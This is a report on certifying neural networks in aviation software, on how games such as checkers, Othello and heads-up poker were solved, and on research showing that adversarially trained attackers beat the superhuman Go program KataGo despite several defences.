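Machine learning also breaks the later steps of the process. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the problems from the viewpoint of three aerospace companies that want to use neural networks.

Tracing each part of the software to a requirement is the first step that fails for a neural network. For a network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude, developers can require that the suggestion be close to the best one, but training sets the individual weights, and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.03 and not 0.04. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether the network contains the equivalent of superfluous code.

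Coverage also fails for neural networks, because the code that runs a network multiplies and adds in much the same order whatever the input, and every neuron takes part to some degree. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, one test case can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. In the warning system above, by contrast, full coverage at Level A meant that the testers had examined four different situations.

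EASA replaces these checks with *learning assurance*. Its definition requires developers to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and offers "sufficient generalisation and robustness". They must do so to "an adequate level of confidence", so the definition does not require certainty.

In practice, the developers first define the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the component has to work. For a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway, this might cover runway types, weather, light and distance. They then collect data that represents those conditions and document where it came from, train the network, and measure its performance on separate data. They also have to show that the network behaves the same way after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computers, which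 are much smaller than the ones used for training.

An operational design domain is usually much looser than the rules of a game. A statement such as "daylight, visibility above five kilometres" does not determine which images the camera will produce, so the domain is not fully specified. A domain can be fully specified if the inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance, speed and heading of another aircraft, because the developers can then give an exact range for each.

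EASA also wants a quantified bound on how well performance on the test data carries over to new data. The simplest is the 3/*n* rule. If a network makes no mistakes on a million test cases drawn independently from the conditions it will meet in service, its error rate there is at most about three in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. The EU funded a two-year project to look for practical methods, and EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the project's subjects as representative data, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness. Like the bound on flight hours, such bounds give no protection against someone who chooses the input.

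### Where the European rules stand

As of December 2026, Europe has guidance, a proposal and a draft standard for learned components, and none of them is a finished rule.

- **The concept papers.** EASA published Issue 2 of its guidance in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives that is not yet definitive. Proposed Issue 3 followed on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.
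- **The regulatory proposal.** EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to respond to them, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.
- **Its successor.** EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In September it was still to come. The work is extensive: EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for both proposals, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from drones to air traffic controllers' licences.
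- **The industry standard.** EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering body based in the United States, are writing a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They had aimed for June 2026. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the working group responsible, it was still a draft in late October, with publication due on 31 December.

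In the meantime, EASA can approve individual projects by setting special conditions based on the concept papers. EASA limits the possible damage by restricting what it will accept. At first, no learned component may be at Level A or B, and all must be trained on labelled examples before they enter service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that the 2025 proposal keeps a limit on criticality and forbids components from learning in operation. Any update must go through a documented change.

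The draft standard has similar limits. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, explains that developers may not use the standard if a failure could be worse than "major". Under both sets of limits, a regulator who approves a learned component is relying heavily on how little harm it could do. MCAS is a reason for caution, since Boeing had also rated an MCAS failure as major in normal flight.

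### Is proof of robustness required?

None of these frameworks appears to require applicants to prove properties of their networks. When EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference of aviation authorities in September, it listed robustness testing among the evidence applicants should supply. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis, which may include robustness guarantees, and say EASA is still exploring formal methods for networks. Applicants may well get credit for a proof, but they may still get approval without one.

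The draft industry standard takes what its presenters call a performance-based approach, in which "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is reasonable for a component whose occasional mistakes a pilot can correct, but it defines safety by average performance. A network that errs on one image in a million is judged on that rate, whether or not someone with a printer and some tape could produce the image on purpose.

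The first issue of the standard does not cover information security. The working group approved a subgroup on the subject in July 2025, and its report was still a draft in October 2026. EASA's concept paper has a section on information security, and the September summary tells authorities to ask how operators will detect cyber threats and misuse. Detecting attacks in service is useful, but it assumes that the system can be attacked.

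But in one passage of the September summary, EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output. A tool that others rely on without such checks should need qualification. This applies the idea behind certificates to regulation, and it could suit an AI system that writes machine-checked proofs about flight software. It doesn't help with a network that advises a pilot in real time, unless something on board can check each piece of advice before the pilot acts on it.

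### Policies learned by trial and error

The game-playing programs in this report mostly learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy according to the results. European regulators have the least to offer for such systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper addresses it, but only as guidance under consultation. SAE International and EUROCAE have put it off to a second issue of their standard, and EUROCAE does not expect even a study of the gaps until June 2027.

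The delay arises because learning assurance relies on a set of examples with known right answers, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such set for reviewers to compare with the operational design domain. The policy generates its own data by acting in a simulator, and the situations it encounters depend on its earlier actions. Changing the policy therefore changes the situations on which developers ought to test it, and a bound calculated from the old situations may not apply to the new ones.

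Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing how they produce the network. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, engineers computed a table of advisories and then trained networks to copy it. That is supervised learning, so it fits the kind of process that EASA accepts, although the table itself is the solution to a problem about sequences of actions. Reviewers can compare the networks with the table, but learning assurance for the networks does not show whether following the table keeps two aircraft apart.

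### The FAA's route

The FAA started from individual applications instead of a general framework. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, applicants use the existing rules wherever they can, and the FAA settles new problems case by case in documents called issue papers. It starts with low-risk uses and with networks that don't change once in service.

Its first example was a cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace, much like the one imagined above. A compact neural network replaces a slow calculation and recommends an altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Collins described the network, its training data and its operational design domain, and supplied test results. The FAA then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that regulators can certify machine learning under existing processes. One of the three, Cofer, works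 for Collins. The function was at Level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage even of ordinary code, so the case didn't test whether anything can replace structural coverage at the levels that require it.

The two regulators also disagree about what they want to look at. The FAA objects that the draft industry standard concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished network. In meetings with industry it has proposed six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and then show that the deployed system meets them:

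- precision, or how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data
- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain and outside it
- expected error in use, as a statistical measure
- the level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs

The FAA's objection is sound, because an adversary attacks the finished network, not the process that produced it. Developers can document every dataset and training run and still end up with a network that fails on an input nobody tried. But most of the six characteristics are statistical, and an applicant could satisfy them with averages. Sensitivity comes closest to a worst-case requirement. An applicant could meet it by measuring how much the output changes for a sample of inputs, or by proving that no input in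 the operational design domain can change the output by more than a stated amount.

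## Which games have been solved, and at what cost?

For some games, people have computed the worst case and built programs that no opponent can beat, whereas regulators approve cockpit software without anyone having found its worst case. Games can be solved this way because their rules specify everything an opponent can do and determine who has won. The obstacles are the amount of computation and the size of the certificate.

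### Why a perfect policy exists

In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved a theorem about finite two-player games without chance or hidden information. In every such game, as Garrido Merchán summarises it, one of the players has a policy that always wins, or else each has a policy that never loses. *Backward induction* turns this into a procedure. It is the method that solved the game of 21 stones. Label every finished position with its result, then label earlier positions from the viewpoint of the player to move:

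- a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent
- a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent
- a draw otherwise

If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, one formula covers all three cases:

> *V*(*p*) = max over moves *m* of −*V*(the position after *m*).

The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The starting position's label is the value of the game. A player who always picks a move that achieves this maximum has an exploitability of zero. Perfect policies therefore also exist for chess and Go, but Zermelo's theorem does not help anyone find them.

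Researchers distinguish three degrees to which a game can be solved. A game is *weakly solved* when they know a perfect policy from the starting position, and *strongly solved* when they know perfect play from every legal position. It is *ultra-weakly solved* when they know only who wins. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of Hex, in which two players place stones to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has no draws and an extra stone never hurts, so if the second player had a winning policy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then use that policy. The first player must therefore have a winning policy, but on large boards nobody knows what it is. An ultra-weak solution is useless for certification because it provides no policy to certify.

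### Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns of six cells, and the first to line up four discs wins. Allen and Allis solved the game independently in 1988. The first player wins by starting in the centre column. Of the other six opening moves, two draw and four lose.

In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) computed the result of all 4,531,985,219,092 positions. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core. The program first worked forward from the empty board, collecting every position that can arise after one move, two moves and so on up to 42. Then it worked backward from the full boards and labelled each position with its result.

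The program stored these positions in *binary decision diagrams*, which resemble flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the board. Positions that share their remaining questions share that part of the chart, so one operation can update billions of them. Böck needed only 50 yes-or-no variables to describe each position, while earlier researchers had used 85. With the older description, the computer's 128 GB of memory was not enough.

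The finished table takes up 89.6 GB, about 0.16 bits per position. It can serve as a certificate because a checker only has to compare each entry with the entries for the positions one move later. Anyone who trusts the checker and its version of the rules does not need to trust Böck's program.

A certificate for a single policy can be much smaller. If every position offers *b* moves and a game lasts *d* moves, there are *b*^*d* lines of play. Fixing one player's replies leaves about *b*^(*d*/2), the square root of that number. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes covering only the positions that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly. For Connect Four, this makes the solution 9,074 times smaller than a strong solution. Takizawa also notes that a program can play using only values and best moves, but an outsider checking it also needs to see why the rejected moves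 are no better.

### Checkers

Schaeffer's group wrote Chinook, a checkers program that was much stronger than any human by 1996. The group took until 2007 to prove that checkers is a draw and to build a program that never loses.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, far too many for a complete table, so Schaeffer and colleagues worked both forward from the start of the game and backward from its end. They used backward induction to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and stored the results in a compressed database of 237 GB. This database holds only about one in 13 million of the game's positions, though some later accounts, including Garrido Merchán's, treat it as covering the whole game.

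They then searched forward from the start until the lines of play they needed reached the database. Players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly and many lines reach it early. The search also skipped everything that could not affect the result. Black has seven possible first moves. For one of them, the group examined all seven White replies and found that the best leads to a draw. For each of the other six, they only had to find one reply that stops Black from winning. They had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

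The forward search covered about 10^14 positions, or one in every five million in the game. The group stored only the top of the proof, about 10 million positions, because the rest would have taken many tens of terabytes. When a game leaves the stored part, the program searches again, which takes about two minutes. Checking the whole proof therefore requires repeating most of the computation.

### Othello

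Othello has about 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it is also a draw, in three steps:

1. List the positions with 50 empty squares, which arise after ten moves. Counting mirror images and rotations as one, there are 2,958,551. An existing program, Edax, estimated the result of each.
2. Choose 2,587 of these positions such that, if the predictions for all of them are right, the whole game is a draw.
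3. Prove the 2,587 predictions by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares.

All the predictions were right. The search examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, a tiny share of those in the game. The resulting player looks up its moves while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses a modified version of Edax to calculate the rest.

The estimates in the first step did not have to be reliable, because a wrong one would have failed at the third step. However, the result does depend on the search code in Edax being correct.

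Much of the computation went into positions that already looked clearly won or lost. Takizawa warns that a solution can't leave out positions just because the estimate is lopsided. Some of them took Edax a long time, possibly because its estimates are systematically wrong in positions that seldom occur in real games, which are the positions an adversary would look for.

Checkers and Othello have both been weakly solved. If the opponent blunders, the program may still only draw, which satisfies a specification of "never lose."

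Both papers also argue that a stray computing error would almost certainly not change the result. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a mistake 40 moves into the game would have to affect every step back to the start to change the result. This is a good reason to believe that checkers is a draw, but a weaker reason to believe that the program never loses, because one wrong entry could lead it into a lost position. An opponent who found that entry could win the same way every time.

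### Chess endings

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and nobody has solved it. But people can strongly solve a smaller domain, endings with few pieces. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tables for up to seven pieces, including kings, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. A commenter on the announcement put the number of positions at 423,836,835,667,331.

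Eight-piece tables need much more storage than seven-piece tables. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables by Marc Bourzutschky that cover many of the eight-piece positions seen in practice, and these alone take up 63 TiB. *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* gives an expected size of about 5 TB after compression for the largest single eight-piece files. A program that consults such tables plays perfectly once few enough pieces remain, but it can still lose before then.

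### Poker

Backward induction does not work for poker, because players cannot see each other's cards. The value of a bet depends on how often the opponent would bluff with each hand it might hold, and that depends on the opponent's policy. A good policy also has to vary its play at random.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of their 2015 paper, describe a program called Cepheus. It plays a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points. Cepheus learned by playing against itself. For every action at every decision point, it kept a running total *R* of how much better that action would have done than its current mixture of actions:

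> new *R*(*a*) = max(0, old *R*(*a*) + the latest advantage of *a*).

In the next round, Cepheus chose each action with a probability proportional to that action's total. If the totals were 3 for raising, 1 for calling and 0 for folding, it would raise three times in four. The total for an action that did badly stopped at zero instead of going negative, so Cepheus could start choosing that action again as soon as it proved useful. The computation needed 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and used 10.9 TB of disk space.

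Bowling and colleagues then calculated how much Cepheus loses to its best response. At each decision, the opponent knows the bets and the shared cards, and can work out from Cepheus's fixed policy how likely each hidden hand is. The opponent can therefore work backward from the end of the hand, calculating the average result of each action and choosing the best. Researchers had long thought this calculation infeasible for a game this large, until a 2011 method used regularities in the game to speed it up. Bowling and colleagues tested their implementation on small games and on simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate independently.

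The exploitability of Cepheus is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. If the big blind is ten dollars, a perfect opponent wins about one cent a hand on average. Unlike the losses that a trained attacker finds, this figure is an upper limit, so it is a bounded guarantee in the sense defined earlier. The same calculation shows that the dealer can expect to win between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. On average, Cepheus wins at least the lower amount as dealer and loses at most the upper amount in the other seat.

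The authors call the game "essentially weakly solved", by which they mean that a human lifetime is too short to tell Cepheus from a perfect player. They imagine someone who plays the best response for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds (one standard deviation). The smallest average loss that would show up with 95 per cent confidence is then

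> 1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds per hand,

which is just above the exploitability of Cepheus. The lifetime is a reasonable yardstick for one person but not for software. At a million hands an hour, a program could play those 61 million hands in under three days. Its average winnings per hand would still obey the bound, but the total would grow for as long as it went on playing.

Bowling and colleagues also measured older programs, both against Cepheus and against their own best responses. In thousandths of a big blind per hand, the losses were:

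| Program | Against Cepheus | Against its best response |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.986 |

A poker player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. From 2008 to 2009, the poker program Hyperborean improved against Cepheus, an almost perfect opponent, but became much more vulnerable to an opponent playing the best possible counter-strategy. Its makers could not have discovered this from match results, even against Cepheus.

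### Can a small network hold a solution?

Perfect play in these games depends on huge tables or long searches. Garrido Merchán investigated how much of it fits into a small neural network whose behaviour people can check completely. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the weights of ten such networks, including the ones described earlier for Nim, Wythoff's game and Connect Four, and two for chess endings. The networks were not trained and do not search when they play.

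The basic component is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are each 0 or 1, then

> max(0, *x*₁ + … + *x*ₖ − (*k* − 1))

equals 1 only when all of them are 1. Such a unit can test whether a move is legal or whether it completes a line. Each condition that holds adds points to a move, with far more for an immediate win than for a good square, and the network plays the move with the highest score. Where these rules still choose a wrong move, the model added an exception, a unit that responds to that one position and overrides the score.

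For six of the networks, a separately written program checked the play from every reachable position against every possible reply:

| Game | Positions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles | 512 | 0 |
| Wythoff's game | 64 | 57 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 |
| Dots and Boxes, four boxes | 4,095 | 556 |
| Othello, 4-by-4 board | 53,651 | 2,537 |
| Connect Four, 4-by-5 board, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 |

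All six networks play perfectly, but the model first had to solve each game by exhaustive search to find the exceptions, so the networks are compressed copies of known solutions. Without its exceptions, the small Connect Four network would choose correctly in 99.3 per cent of positions, and an adversary would aim for the other 751.

The number of exceptions to a simple rule depends more on a game's tactics than on its size. In Dots and Boxes, a player who completes a box moves again, and declining a box is sometimes better, so the obvious rule, "complete a box when you can", often fails.

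One chess network had to checkmate a lone king with a king and rook, and the other with a king and queen. The model gave them rules but no exceptions. Garrido Merchán checked their moves in every legal position and then had each play 3,000 full games against an opponent that always chose the worst reply for the network.

| | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Positions checked | 175,168 | 144,508 |
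| Legal moves | 100% | 100% |
| Mate in one found, where there is one | 84.9% | 100% |
| Moves that bring mate closer | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Full games won | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5 per cent of the games. The queen network never lost its queen or allowed an avoidable stalemate, but it usually moved its pieces aimlessly until the game reached the move limit.

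Garrido Merchán argues that the rules work where a single pass through the network can check a local condition that settles the move, such as an immediate mate or a balanced position in Nim. Forcing mate with a rook can take 16 moves, and most of them achieve nothing that such a check could detect. In a separate attempt at the same task, Claude Opus 5 instead built networks that store a table of the distance to mate for each position. These force mate from every legal position, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen. A network of this kind can play these endings perfectly without searching, but the model found no short rule that does the same.

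A theorem in the paper shows why such a table may have to grow. A network with *k* yes-or-no conditions on each of *A* possible moves can distinguish at most 2^(*kA*) patterns, and without exceptions it has to treat all positions with the same pattern alike. If the number of positions grows while *k* and *A* stay fixed, more and more positions share a pattern, and some of them need exceptions whenever their best moves differ. Wythoff's game is the only one for which Garrido Merchán proves that the table has to grow. For the other games, better rules might shrink it.

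Another attempt at the task, by a fresh copy of Claude Sonnet 5, revealed a weakness in exhaustive checking. The model wrote both a chess network and the program that checked it, and both wrongly ruled out a king capturing an undefended rook. The check of every position found nothing wrong because the checker had the same error as the network. The mistake showed up only when the model played out whole games. Even in a domain with complete rules, a certificate depends on the checker encoding those rules correctly.

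### The size of Go

Each of the 361 points on a full-size Go board is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements. In 2016 Tromp calculated that about 2 × 10^170 of them are legal. A table of that size is impossible because the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A weak solution would not need every position, but the searches for checkers and Othello both examined more than the square root of the number of positions in the game. For Go, that square root is about 10^85.

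The rule against recreating an earlier position also makes the legal moves depend on the history of the game, so a table that lists only the stones on the board may give the wrong answer. Checkers has a milder version of this problem, because a repeated position can mean a draw, and Schaeffer and colleagues had to develop an improved algorithm to deal with it.

Erik van der Werf's program solved Go on the 5-by-5 board in 2002. On that board, the first player starts in the centre and wins every point. By 2009, van der Werf and Mark Winands had solved all rectangular boards of up to 30 points.

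Even the small 9-by-9 Go board, on which many beginners learn, has about 10^38 legal positions, ten billion times as many as Othello. The best analysis of it comes from KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, whose opening books estimate the result of millions of positions. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the main lines judged to be draws have stayed draws since the 2024 version, but many evaluations deeper in the books have flipped from winning to losing. One move that had looked bad now looks like a draw, though the books' maintainer warns that it might turn out to be losing again if the books grow.

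## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak adversaries?

Nobody can compute perfect play for full-size Go, so the strongest programs rely on neural networks and search. Nobody can calculate these programs' worst case either, so researchers have looked for it by training attackers. Their main target has been KataGo, the program behind the 9-by-9 opening books, which plays far better than any human. In 2022 one group trained an attacker that won almost every game against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. KataGo's developers and other researchers have since tried several defences, but newly trained attackers have beaten every one tested against them.

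### How KataGo picks a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The *policy head* gives each possible move a probability, as a first guess at what a strong player would choose. The *value head* estimates each player's chance of winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the 2022 network played about as well as a top-100 European player even when it chose moves using only the policy head.

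KataGo improves on this first guess with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position it has not examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into its estimate for every move along the line. Then it starts again from the top. To decide which move *a* to follow at each step, programs of this kind pick the one with the highest

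> *Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result the search has found so far after move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the policy head's probability for *a*, *N* is the number of times the search has passed through the position, *n*(*a*) is the number of those times it then followed *a*, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second favours plausible moves that the search has rarely tried. The number of *visits* is the number of positions the search examines before KataGo moves. About 64 visits are enough to make a recent network superhuman.

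In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer describes the training as a feedback loop. The network plays better with search than alone, so KataGo plays many games against itself with search, and the training adjusts the network to predict each game's winner and the moves the search preferred. The improved network then makes the search stronger.

Search and self-play both depend on the value head. If the value head rates a doomed group of stones as safe until just before the capture, the search will find the mistake only if it looks ahead as far as the capture, and self-play will correct the mistake only if KataGo's games against itself contain such groups.

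### Training an attacker against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker to beat KataGo using a modified version of KataGo's own training method. The attacker is a smaller network of the same type, but it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves. When its tree search reaches a position where KataGo would move, it takes the move from KataGo's network. The attacker therefore needs to be able to run that network on any position, but it has no access to the weights. During a game it can only place stones or pass.

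An attacker that starts with random weights would lose every game against a strong opponent and learn little. The researchers therefore began with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker won often enough, they moved the attacker to a later version or gave KataGo more visits.

A program that beats KataGo might simply be better at Go. To count as an attack in the researchers' sense, it should need much less computation than KataGo's training did, and it should lose to players KataGo beats.

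Their first attacker met both conditions. It played under the computer scoring rule, as Timbers and colleagues' attacker had against another program. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, far ahead as humans would score the game, passed. The attacker then passed too, ending the game, and under the computer rule KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo.

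The researchers easily fixed this weakness by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and this attacker found another weakness, which nobody has managed to remove.

### The cyclic attack

The new attacker first gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could save the ring with a few ordinary moves but doesn't make them. For most of the game, its value head gives it a more than 99 per cent chance of winning, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

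This *cyclic attack* won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, which played with 4,096 visits. KataGo still lost 41 of 50 games with a million visits and 36 of 50 with ten million, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits, and giving it more did not help.

The attack also worked without retraining against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an opponent that loses to amateurs should not win any games at this level.

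People have had more success. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and used its strategy without a computer's help. This player won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several more programs with cyclic attacks. Since people can learn the strategy, the weakness must cover a class of positions rather than a single sequence of moves.

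### Three tests of robustness

Tseng and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, asked whether anyone could defend a Go program against such attacks. They used the three tests described at the start of this report: the program must not make blunders that a human would avoid, training an attacker must take a lot of computation, and more search must be able to overcome the program's weaknesses. For the first test, they imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. A program could therefore lose to a stronger player and still pass, as long as an ordinary person could not have done better in its place.

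The researchers tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first. Since December 2022 they have started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from hand-made positions with a cyclic attack under way. For the second, the researchers trained a KataGo network and an attacker over nine rounds. In each round, the network played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved network. The third was a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

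Each row of the table gives a program, its visits per move, and an attacker's win rate against it. The compute column compares the attacker's training compute with that of the program it attacked, counting the training of any earlier attacker it started from. All the attackers used 600 visits.

| Program attacked | Its visits | Attacker | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
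| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | original cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | original cyclic | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | retrained cyclic | 9% | 75% |
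| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | retrained cyclic | 9% | 56% |
| Nine-round network | 512 | "atari", a cyclic variant | 5% | 81% |
| Nine-round network | 512 | "stall", a cyclic variant | 9% | 91% |
| Nine-round network | 4,096 | ninth-round cyclic | 26% | 59% |
| Nine-round network | 65,536 | ninth-round cyclic | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 512 | original cyclic | 393% | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% |

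The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, who reported the original attacker's compute as 14 per cent. Tseng and colleagues recalculated it as 10 per cent.

### How each defence failed

KataGo's extra training positions stopped the original attacker almost completely. By May 2023 it won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But the attack worked again after further training. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network was trained from one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The researchers estimate that this additional training took the equivalent of 293 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 41,500 V100 days they estimate were used to train the May 2024 network.

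In the *gift attack*, which involves no ring, KataGo's December 2023 network lets the attacker capture two stones for no reason, in a position where the natural reply is to take one stone back. That reply would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and the attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that was effectively dead. The network receives the forbidden moves as input, but its predictions in these positions stay the same when the repetition rule changes. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, and similar shapes are usually harmless. The attack takes only two or three moves, so a deeper search finds it more easily than it finds a cyclic attack.

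The nine-round network was trained on far more attacks. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker won 42 per cent of its games even when the network used 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained the "atari" attacker without access to the networks from the intermediate rounds. It started from an early attacker that didn't use rings but still developed a cyclic attack.

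The extra training also weakened the network in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network beat the nine-round network in 66 per cent of games. The researchers had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for robustness, but the nine-round network was still not safe from attack.

The vision transformer was a new program, trained from scratch on games against itself. It needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players, and won two of three games against professionals. Some percentages in the table exceed 100 because the transformer had so little training. The original attacker had already used about four times as much computation as the transformer, and adapting it took another 409 processor-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer.

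All these programs fail the first test, because an amateur can defend against the attacks virtually every time. The results of the other two tests are a matter of degree. The defences make attacks require more compute, and more search helps. Increasing the visits 16-fold, from 4,096 to 65,536, lowered the win rates of the attackers in the table by 17 to 38 percentage points.

### Convolutions, self-play or poor generalisation?

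The *convolutional* design that KataGo shared with other Go programs may contribute to these losses but cannot fully explain them. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so a signal needs many layers to travel around a large ring. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. In a transformer, every layer can relate any point on the board to any other, yet the vision transformer lost to the same type of attack and misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards.

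Convolutional layers may still contribute. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the original cyclic attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of its games and the mixed one lost 24 per cent. This is a real improvement, but the attacker was two years old and had trained against a different program. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the defences in the table had also done well against old attackers.

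Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likelier cause. A program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore strategies it never uses, and two copies of KataGo rarely build rings. The poker program Cepheus also learned by self-play, but in every training round it updated its estimates for every decision point in the game. KataGo learns only from positions that occur in its games, so a mistake in a rare position can persist no matter how long it trains.

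However, Ju and colleagues tested networks trained on a million games between strong human players, not on self-play, and the convolutional network still misjudged rings. Rings are rare in human games too, so the shortage of examples may matter more than who played the games.

A shortage of examples would do less harm if networks generalised better from the ones they have. Wu explains the problem in Go Magic's interview. An *eye* is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes can never be captured. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This rule of thumb fails for a group that loops back on itself, because the stones around the eye may be connected through the rest of the loop. Such a group can have two eyes that look false and still be safe. People can be fooled by this at first, but they usually understand it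 after one explanation. A network trained on few examples of such groups applies what works for ordinary ones.

Wu says that adding examples corrects most of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but that the problem is "still unsolved". Rings vary in size, in the number and type of their eyes, in how many empty points they touch and in what surrounds them, and these features combine in more ways than anyone can list. The strongest evidence for this explanation is the nine-round network, which had trained on many cyclic attacks but kept losing to small variations that a human player finds equally easy to defend against.

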